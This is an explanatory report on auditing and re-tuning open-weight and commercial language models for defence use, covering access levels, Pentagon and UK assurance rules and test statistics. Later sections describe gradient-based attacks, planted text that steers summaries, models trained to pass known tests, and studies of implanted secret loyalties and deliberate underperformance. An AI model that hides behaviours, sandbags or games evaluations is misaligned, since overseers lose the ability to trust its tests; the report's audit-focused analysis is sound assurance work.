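# Auditing and re-tuning open-weight and commercial AI models for defence use

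## Open-weight, commercial and purpose-built models in defence

Armed forces use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to translate, draft, summarise and plan. An armed force can train such a model itself, but the US military has so far relied mainly on models that companies trained for civilian customers. That leaves any auditing and re-tuning to the buyer. An audit is a structured examination of a model by someone other than its developer, against stated criteria. Re-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it knows or how it behaves. The buyer's need for either depends on the model's intended use, and what the vendor provides limits how much the buyer can do.

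### Weights, training and re-tuning

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights, or parameters. A fairly short program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Beam, a model that the New York company Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. This reduces computation, but all the weights must still be stored. At two bytes each they take up about a terabyte, so Beam needs a server with several specialised chips.

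Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The training program takes a passage of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After very many such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and on practice tasks with rewards for success. At this stage the model acquires most of its habits in answering, including its refusals, where it declines to answer because training has marked a request as unsafe or forbidden. The practice stage alone can be very large. Marshall reports that Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia chips.

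Re-tuning, or fine-tuning, continues a model's training from its finished weights, using far less material. An army might train a civilian model on its doctrine manuals, or on exchanges in which the model answers questions about munitions that the civilian version declines. This costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, but it alters the same weights that produce everything else the model does. The weights behind the model's refusals aren't cleanly separate from those behind its ability to use French, for example, so training aimed at one can disturb the other.

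### What a buyer can get

The most limited arrangement is access over a network, in which the customer sends a prompt through an interface (an API) and receives a response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly sell their models this way, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). The weights stay in the vendor's cloud. The vendor can replace the model at any time, and the customer can re-tune it only if the vendor offers that as a service.

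A vendor can also install the same closed model on a government system. Prompts then stay within government systems, which removes much of the concern about secrecy, but the staff who use the model still cannot access its weights. The model is a commercial product in either arrangement.

With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron or Beam, the buyer downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and alters them as it likes. Companies and journalists often call these models "open source", but some of them don't qualify. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation both require information about the training data in their definitions, and that Llama plainly fails the Open Source Initiative's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that openness enhances safety and security, in a remark quoted in TechSpot's account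 of the Pentagon's purchases. Huang has a product to sell, and his claim needs a qualification. Anyone can look at an open model's weights, but half a trillion numbers are hard to interpret, and without the training data nobody outside the company, including an auditor, can check what the model learned from.

A fully open model comes with its training data as well as its weights. In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team (2025) presented a model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and called it the strongest fully open model. The team says it "approaches" the performance of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so at the end of 2025 full openness still meant some loss of capability. Nvidia has since published the weights, data and training recipes for a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as the newsletter Latent Space noted.

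A purpose-built model is trained for defence from the start, and the buyer or its contractor controls the data and the training. A civilian model re-tuned for military use does not qualify, whatever it is called, because its general training was done elsewhere and for other purposes. The obvious obstacle to building a model from scratch is cost. Reflection, a start-up with only one model, has signed for $7.3 billion of computing capacity, the sum of the two deals Forlini lists.

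### Networks with no outside connection

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) divides its work among separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material, and both are air-gapped (isolated from outside networks), according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The Pentagon grades cloud systems on a parallel scale of Impact Levels. Level 6 systems store and process information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and level 7 systems handle more sensitive work.

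An air-gapped network has no connection to a vendor's cloud, so any model used on it has to run on machines inside the network. This favoured open-weight models as long as the makers of closed models served them only from their own data centres, because any cleared engineer could download open weights outside and carry them in.

Open-weight models have mostly lost their advantage in classified settings. By early 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude was already running in such settings, largely through Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system run by the software company Palantir. Models on air-gapped networks still need local weights, but those weights no longer have to be open. An open-weight model still gives the buyer a copy that no vendor can withdraw or quietly change, and whose internals the buyer's own staff can examine.

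The air gap blocks network traffic but does nothing about the contents of a file that someone carries across it. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned in the IBTimes UK article that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after its transfer to a classified one. He was talking about software, but model weights are transferred the same way and are much harder to read than code. Isolation also prevents the vendor's staff from seeing what happens inside, so they can't catch faults or misuse that they might notice in a cloud service.

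### From Llama to the May 2026 agreements

Llama brought the military use of open weights to public attention, and Chinese military researchers adapted it before Meta had invited any military to use it. On 1 November 2024, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2024), Reuters reported on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had re-tuned Llama 2 13B, an early model with 13 billion weights, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence explicitly forbade this, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* noted. The case is good evidence that a licence does not restrain an army that already has the weights, though the paper concerned potential applications and so is poor evidence that Chinese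 units were relying on Llama.

Within days, Meta made Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on national security, as its president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). The first applications were modest. Engadget reported in *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* that Oracle was building a tool on Llama to synthesise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. The article also mentioned similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta extended the offer to more allies in September 2025.

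A month before that, OpenAI had released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. This let defence users run an OpenAI model on an air-gapped network without OpenAI's help. Take-up among developers in general has been middling. Forlini found gpt-oss nineteenth on the leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, with Nemotron sixth and Chinese models at the top. Popularity there is weak evidence of fitness for military work, but it shows where the open-weight field is strongest.

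The largest change came on 1 May 2026, when the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had agreed terms with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Anthropic, in dispute with the department over limits on military use, was not among them. The department described all eight as frontier AI companies, but their roles differ. SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, supplies closed models, as do OpenAI and Google. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide much of the computing that models run on. Nvidia and Reflection supply open models.

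The stated aim was to avoid dependence on one vendor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. By then, about 90% of the classified work that used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon can therefore change models within months, but Michael's figures don't show whether it can re-examine them that quickly. The public record is also thin. In May, officials gave no deployment dates, contract values or indication of which models would run first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Warren objected in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*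 (2026) to how little Congress and the public had learned about the tools' use.

Reflection is an exception because it had not released a model when it signed, so its agreement cannot have rested on an outside audit of a released product. It previewed Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release also includes compressed versions for smaller machines, templates for re-tuning, and tools to measure how re-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. For a buyer who intends to alter the model, those tools may matter more than a slightly higher benchmark score, but because the developer made them, an auditor would also want tools from other sources.

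Beam matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that already had a successor, in Reflection's tests. A day before Beam's weights appeared, Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open under a more restrictive licence. Neither matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, according to the companies' own published scores. A US or allied force that wants open weights therefore has a choice of US models, which it largely lacked in May, but they are not the strongest in the class. That choice may narrow again. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a report that Nvidia has been in talks to invest more in Reflection or to buy it, and a purchase would leave the May group with one supplier of open models instead of two.

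### The uses at stake

"Military AI" covers systems with very different risks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into decision support, weapons, logistics and mission support, and administration, and argues that an objection to one type often doesn't apply to another. Language models matter most for the following uses.

| Use | What the model does | Where a mistake tends to go |
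|---|---|---|
| Translation | Renders foreign text, such as an intercepted message, in the analyst's language | Past a reader who does not know the original language |
| Staff drafting | Writes letters, briefings and reports from an officer's notes | Back to the officer, who knows the matter and can correct it |
| Intelligence summaries | Condenses many reports into one | Into an omission, which the reader has no way of noticing |
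| Planning | Proposes routes, supplies and courses of action | Into every order that builds on the plan |
| Target nomination | Proposes or ranks things and people to attack | Into a strike, which nobody can take back |

This list does not include weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude the use of its technology to direct such weapons.

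Many people use AI for everyday defence work, but there is little evidence about the quality of the results. The War Department counted 1.3 million users in five months on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and hundreds of thousands of agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks in several steps. Counts of users and prompts cannot show whether the answers were right. One official told Vincent in September that he could not build agents on the platform, and that he could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. He is a single anonymous source, and permissions may differ between offices.

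Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that US forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At that rate, a person may have little time to check each proposal. Maven combines many kinds of software, so the figure cannot be used to determine what any language model contributed.

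The uses in the table can also feed into one another. An analyst's summary of intercepted messages may inform a planner's map, which may inform a list of targets, so a model approved for summaries can end up influencing a strike. Wood and colleagues similarly write that whether a use is permissible usually depends far more on context than on the system. Approval for a use therefore has to cover where the output goes next.

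There are three possible answers to the question of whether an armed force can make an existing open-weight or commercial model good enough for such work. The first is that existing models suffice if someone independent audits them and repeats the audit after every change. The second is that they suffice for some uses, such as drafting and translation, but not for others, such as target nomination. The third is that defence needs its own models, trained from the start on data and by people under its control.

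## Deciding how much assurance a use requires

Whether an existing model is good enough depends on what an armed force wants it for and how often the force can tolerate a failure. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The stated use matters because a buyer may learn almost nothing about how a model will do one job from evidence about another.

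### The assurance case

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the remaining doubts. The method comes from safety engineering, where regulators often base their approval on a safety case. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. An assurance case has the same form but can concern any property, such as accuracy or secrecy.

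Suppose an intelligence staff wants a re-tuned open-weight model to summarise the night's reports. The main claim might be that no more than 1 summary in 100 will mislead the analyst on a point that matters, provided the tool condenses up to 30 English-language reports and the analyst has the originals. This defines "acceptable" numerically and excludes reports in Russian and readers who lack the originals. Four sub-claims could support the main claim.

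| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries are accurate and complete | Analysts compare 299 summaries of randomly drawn past reports with the originals and find no serious error | Reviewers may overlook omissions, and the next crisis may produce different reports |
| Text planted in a report does not steer the tool | A team with a month and full access to the weights tries to make the tool drop or invent facts, and fails | An enemy service may have more time and better methods |
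| Analysts notice errors | Testers plant errors in summaries and count how many the analysts catch | Tired analysts may check less |
| The tool in use is the tool that passed the tests | Technicians compare a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings with that of the tested copy | Other software around the model may have changed |

If the analysts' checks catch some of the tool's errors, the tool can fall slightly short of its target without misleading anyone. The other three sub-claims must all hold. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 15%.

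An assurance case can easily become a collection of favourable evidence. Khlaaf and West point out that safety engineers address this with "defeaters", stated reasons why a claim could be false even if the evidence for it is sound. In this example, the past reports used for the comparison might also have been in the contractor's re-tuning data. If so, 299 good summaries would show very little, because the tool would have been trained on the answers. The remedy is for a separate team to test the tool on reports held back from re-tuning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires this separation for all machine learning, in a directive that binds the ministry's staff.

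The case also lapses if the summaries start going to a planning cell that never sees the originals. The weights would be the same, but analysts would no longer check the summaries and an omission could do more harm. The staff would therefore need a new claim, probably with a stricter threshold.

### Why alignment, security and interpretability come in degrees

A buyer might hope for a certificate that a model is aligned, secure and interpretable. Such a certificate would mean little without further details.

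Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its legitimate principals intend, so it depends on whose intent counts. A civilian model that declines to explain how a fuse works does what its vendor intended but not what an army's ordnance instructor wants. Re-tuning can make it do what the instructor wants, against the vendor's original intent. Alignment also depends on the inputs. A model may follow a staff officer's intent reliably on routine reports but not on a long, contradictory set, and testers can try only a sample of the inputs it will receive. They can therefore report only how often it did what a named group wanted in a described range of situations. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model is safe, because a system can do exactly what its users intend and still cause harm. Khlaaf and West therefore object to treating alignment as a synonym for safety.

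How secure a tool is depends on who is attacking it. One that withstands a clerk typing into a chat window may still fail against a foreign intelligence service. If the model is open-weight, that service can download the same original weights and practise its attacks in private as often as it likes. A useful security claim therefore has to specify the attacker's skill, time and access, as the table does for the planted text. The UK ministry requires an analysis of reasonable threats, including those to supply chains and data, and designs that reduce the openings for attack as far as is reasonably practicable. Project teams must then tell the official who owns the risk about every known vulnerability that remains.

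Interpretability is the degree to which people can read a model's internal workings in a way that explains and predicts its behaviour. One measure is how much of the behaviour an explanation covers. An engineer may find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a report mentions artillery, and still not know why the summary left out a village. Another is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed and isn't merely plausible. Testers can check this by experiment. If the tool's stated reason for putting a report first is its date, they can change only the date. If the report stays first, the stated reason was probably wrong, or at least incomplete.

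The ministry accepts that individual decisions can be difficult or impossible to explain in terms people understand. It wants models to give explanations and measures of uncertainty suited to their users, but it relies on testing to judge overall risk. This is reasonable for many uses, but it makes the judgement depend heavily on test results. Simple arithmetic shows how much assurance those results can provide.

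### What a clean test run can establish

Suppose the tool fails on a proportion *p* of all the jobs it will meet, and testers draw *n* jobs at random from that same pool. Each job succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can then rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By the usual 95% standard, they exclude every *p* for which

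(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which is the same as *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the right-hand side of the second formula is 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials. For small rates, the number of trials is close to 3 divided by *p*, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

Engineers already have a comparable scale, called Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Each level specifies a band for how often a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. Khlaaf and West give these bands as examples of risk thresholds. The last column below applies the formula to the highest failure rate each band allows.

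| Level | Permitted failures on demand | Trials without failure needed to exclude a worse rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a summary with its sources, 299 trials take about 150 hours and 29,956 take about 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one person's work. An army could run the smaller test for every new version of a tool, but could probably run the larger one only occasionally.

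The 95% means that a tool failing on at least 1 job in 100 would get through 299 trials without a failure no more than about one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Testers can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials instead, but they have to choose the plan before they start. Extending a test after seeing a failure makes a bad tool more likely to pass. Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Among 20 versions that each fail on 1 job in 100, the chance that at least one passes all 299 trials is about 64%.

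The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure and that the trials are independent. If reviewers spot only half of the serious omissions, 299 trials without a recorded failure rule out only rates above about 2 in 100, rather than 1 in 100. Three hundred prompts written from ten templates may amount to little more than ten separate tests, since a model that handles one version of a template will probably handle the rest.

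Changed inputs are a bigger problem for armed forces. A sample of last year's reports represents next year's only if the enemy, the terrain, the sensors and the slang stay roughly the same, and a war changes all of them. The model may also change, because re-tuning or a vendor's update alters the weights that were tested in the old trials. The ministry therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviours after an update, in case the model has lost an old ability while gaining a new one.

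The calculation doesn't hold against an adversary, because inputs no longer arrive by chance. A tool might mishandle an odd phrase that occurs naturally in 1 report in 10 million. Thirty thousand random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovered the phrase could put it into every message he expected his opponent to intercept, and the failure rate on those messages would approach 100%. More random trials wouldn't help much. Testers have to search for such inputs as an attacker would, and also for hidden aims that a model might not show under ordinary testing. If they find nothing, the assurance this provides depends on their skill, and there is no formula for it like the one above.

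### How Britain matches scrutiny to risk

The British directive applies these ideas without numbers. It requires confidence in a system to be proportionate to how much people rely on it, and the ministry declined to provide a "dependability scale". Officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate, and continue to do so while the system is in use.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), every AI use gets a rating that combines the impact of a failure with its likelihood, and this rating determines who must approve the use. Minor and moderate risks stay within the service or command. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, for example by the committee that approves investments. The most serious risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. AI in kinetic effects (the use of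 physical force) gets special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the project must halt until its managers can control the risk.

The directive exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk, though users must still check it. It covers language models used for personnel work and AI that helps to develop courses of action. The same model could therefore be exempt when used to edit a memo but need a committee's approval when used to propose a plan.

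Several requirements affect models that somebody else trained. Before reusing or re-training one, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and intended operating conditions to understand the risk. A supplier that builds on third-party software, including open-source software, must give compelling arguments that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The ministry acknowledges that such components are hard to assure as thoroughly as bespoke software. It also accepts that some applications will carry too much assurance risk, and forbids using AI in them.

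The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if controls "are in place and working as intended". This is a weakness, because a team that proposes a human check on every output can claim a lower rating, which may then bring less examination of whether the check works. The extra attention to kinetic uses closes part of this gap, but it doesn't clearly cover an intelligence summary that reaches a targeting cell two steps later.

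Outsiders can't easily tell how teams rate risk in practice. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, developed a toolkit for this. It begins by quickly sorting projects by risk and follows the directive's levels of approval, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*. The toolkit is in Part 2 of the directive, which *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams produced with the laboratory's help, lists as unavailable to the public. The published part therefore shows who must approve a system, but not how a team decides that a risk is "moderate" rather than "major".

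### Testing at the Pentagon after the 2025 cuts

The United States also has a standard for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West cite MIL-STD-882, under which Pentagon engineers eliminate hazards where they can, minimise the rest and apply fixed risk thresholds. Independent scrutiny, however, depends largely on what kind of programme a system belongs to. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had performed badly, to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The law requires the office to oversee major acquisition programmes, which Congress defines mainly by cost. A commercial language model can cost far less than such a programme and still influence decisions about whom to attack.

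Coverage is thinner outside that category. The "middle tier" is a route for fielding equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to cover such programmes and classified ones. *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, describes the office's reach more broadly, reporting that the services can run small experiments without the office but must have anything they field at scale tested. GAO's question suggests that the duty has gaps, and a model that spreads from a pilot to thousands of users could fall into one.

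In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Accounts of the size of the cuts differ because they start from different staff counts. Press reports at the time described a cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and a leader. Warren's office says staff fell by about 74% and the budget by almost 80%. The posts listed in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilians in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the testing office has regained some of its posts. Its cyber assessment team, which is probably the most relevant to AI security, went from 10 posts to 5 and then back to 9.

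The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four by January. These ratios understate the extra load, because Hegseth also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know.

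Opinions differ about the consequences. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). Mark Cancian, a defence analyst who once worked with the office, told t3n that the office would not go from effective to ineffective, though some problems might now come to light only in combat. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes and reduced the capacity for oversight. That finding concerns risk and does not show that any particular system has failed.

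Outside checking has also become harder because the office removed its public reports in summer 2026, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. An official attributed the removal to a fear that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US vulnerabilities, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is plausible, but adversaries could have already copied the years of reports that were public, so the removal mostly affects people who would have relied on future ones.

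The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for AI principles, is also understaffed, with only 3 of its 10 authorised posts filled as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The article also reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April. The working council that connects the division with the rest of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

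Pentagon policy for software is more promising. In a December 2025 review, GAO found some good practices in the rules for buying software, but they were largely missing from the routes that account for most weapons spending, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO looked for practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' views throughout. These suit language models well because the models change so often. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, but had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to Warren's office.

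### The charge that developers have moved the thresholds

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, argue that the problem is more fundamental than staffing. In their account, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for some benefit. Analysts turn that tolerance into a threshold above which someone must act. Engineers then write a safety case to show that a particular system meets the threshold. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life. He thought a technologist in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable.

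Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of reversing the older practice, in which the target comes first and the safety case has to meet it. They quote a definition, which they trace to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, of a robustness target "set based on a safety case". They also argue that developers substitute general benchmarks and red-teaming (probing a model for harmful outputs) for tests against the requirements of one application. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve a particular design against specific airworthiness rules and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West fault the Pentagon on the same grounds. Task Force Lima, its first effort to evaluate generative AI for military use, chose to measure capabilities, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid" experimentation.

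The quoted wording supports the charge about the order of steps, but it is weaker evidence that developers use talk of an arms race to get lower standards accepted. Company frameworks mainly address catastrophic misuse or loss of control across all of a model's users, so it is unsurprising that they give no failure rate for intelligence summaries. The danger comes when a defence buyer treats such a framework as a certificate for a military use. Khlaaf and West are least convincing when they set aside worries about a model's own aims as speculative. A model that acts against its instructions is a possible cause of harm, and a conventional hazard analysis can include it.

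A defender of graded assurance can reply that safety engineering is also graded, as the SIL bands show, and that grading is sound if someone sets the threshold before testing begins. If testers see 6 failures in 300 trials and only then decide that 98% is good enough, their test could not have rejected anything. If they had set a limit of 1 in 100 beforehand, the same result would have been a failure. An armed force may have good reason to relax a limit in wartime, but a named official should then change the limit openly, so that nobody has to reinterpret the test.

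The British directive partly meets this condition. It requires teams to define performance targets for the operating context and to show, with a confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them. It also treats measures of acceptable performance as part of a system's requirements, which normally come before testing. But it gives no figures, and it allows "tailoring" where a system cannot comply. The US agreements of May 2026 limit the supplied models to "lawful operational use", which restricts their purpose but does not set an acceptable failure rate.

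A limit fixed early can still be too lax. The ministry allows the argument that AI is acceptable if it carries no more risk than the person or system it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The ministry's approach seems fair for its own example, planning a lorry's route, but less fair for a language model that works much faster than people. A tool with an analyst's error rate and ten times the output makes ten times as many errors, and every copy of it may make the same mistake on the same day. A limit on total harm over a period would deal with this better than a comparison of error rates.

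Khlaaf and West would still ask who sets the limit, and they want it decided through democratic deliberation. Secrecy makes that difficult for individual systems, but a legislature could set limits for broad classes of use, based on the harm a mistake can do, and leave officials to apply them to classified tools.

### A drafting tool and a target list

For a model that drafts routine letters for an officer who knows the subject, the staff might set a limit of 1 draft in 20 with a serious factual error, since the officer will read each one before signing it. A run of 59 trials without such an error supports that limit, and a few people could complete the test in a week. Deception is a smaller worry because the inputs come mostly from colleagues, and a mistake usually requires no more than an apology. A competent existing model could plausibly pass, and the staff could repeat the test after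 every update.

Target nomination is much harder to assure. If a tool wrongly nominated a protected person or building once in 100 times, a campaign with 13,000 targets, like the one in Iran, would produce about 130 wrong nominations. At 1 in 10,000, it would still produce one or two. To support the stricter rate, testers would need 29,956 cases without an error, each with a reliable record of what was at the location. Such records are scarce, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make future cases look different from those tested.

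A second check could in theory reduce the burden. If the tool errs once in 100 uses and a human reviewer catches 99 of every 100 errors, the combined error rate is 1 in 10,000. But the reviewer's performance needs evidence too. By the same bound, testers would have to plant 299 errors and see the reviewer catch all of them. The multiplication also assumes that the reviewer's lapses are independent of the tool's errors, which is unlikely if the reviewer reads a fluent summary written by the same model. The reviewer may also have little time. At the pace of the Iran campaign, one person working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target.

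Trials can therefore justify using an existing model for the letters, but no realistic number of cases could justify using one for the target list. A weapons review would add legal conditions, and a failure rate cannot show whether they are met. A purpose-built model would need just as many trials, because the bound does not depend on who trained the model or on what data. It would have an advantage only if other evidence, such as complete records of its training data, could rule out failures that trials are unlikely to reveal.

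## Choosing a model and securing the access an audit needs

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can still run 299 trials and count the failures. Finding the cause of a failure, or the rare input that an enemy would exploit, usually requires deeper access. A buyer has the most leverage over a vendor before signing a contract, so when choosing a model it needs to settle what access its auditors will have.

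### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how access limits an audit. With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs, which is enough to run test sets and try tricking the model by hand. But the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter the vendor placed in front of it. An army that plans to run the model without the filter would then be relying on tests of a different system. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

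Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose a summarising tool always picks the most likely word and correctly describes a road as "mined". If adding an irrelevant sentence to the source report cuts the probability of "mined" from 99% to 55%, the summary stays the same, but the auditor can see from the probabilities that the tool is close to an error.

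White-box access gives an auditor the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input), the gradients and the ability to re-tune the model. A gradient measures how much an output would change if each of the numbers behind it changed slightly. Training programs use gradients to adjust the weights, but an auditor can hold the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the input so that a harmful output becomes more likely. Words can't be changed by small fractions, so attack programs use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, try them, keep the best and repeat. The result is often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

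An auditor with access to a model's activations can test what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning the model can only turn up examples of pandering or fail to find any. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. An army could check in the same way whether a planning assistant represents the rank of the officer using it. These methods are still imperfect, and a better classifier might find what the first one missed.

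An auditor who is allowed to re-tune the model can look for abilities that the developer's training suppressed but did not remove, since re-tuning on a small number of examples can bring them back. This also gives an army that intends to re-tune the model anyway practice at doing so.

Having a model's weights does not give an auditor its training data, code, documentation or the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues treat access to these as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. An auditor with the training data can check whether the test questions were in it and can trace a fault to its source.

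### Whether deeper access finds more

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the system's responses to queries show how it would behave in use. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss the effect of a filter or of the vendor's standing instructions to the model.

Experimental results are also mixed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. They then gave an automated investigator various tools for finding the behaviours. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under examination, so inventive questioning worked better than Casper and colleagues' argument would suggest. In a smaller exercise, Taylor, Black and colleagues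 (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that querying failed to detect models trained to underperform on purpose. Permission to re-tune the models helped most, but the auditors still judged only two of five correctly. Access to the weights lets an auditor use all of these methods instead of relying on prompts alone, which may not reveal the fault.

Besides access to the model, an auditor needs information about it and time to study it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with it. Other outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days. An auditor with full access for four days could easily learn less than one who can only prompt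 the model but has two months, especially if setting up the software takes three of the four days.

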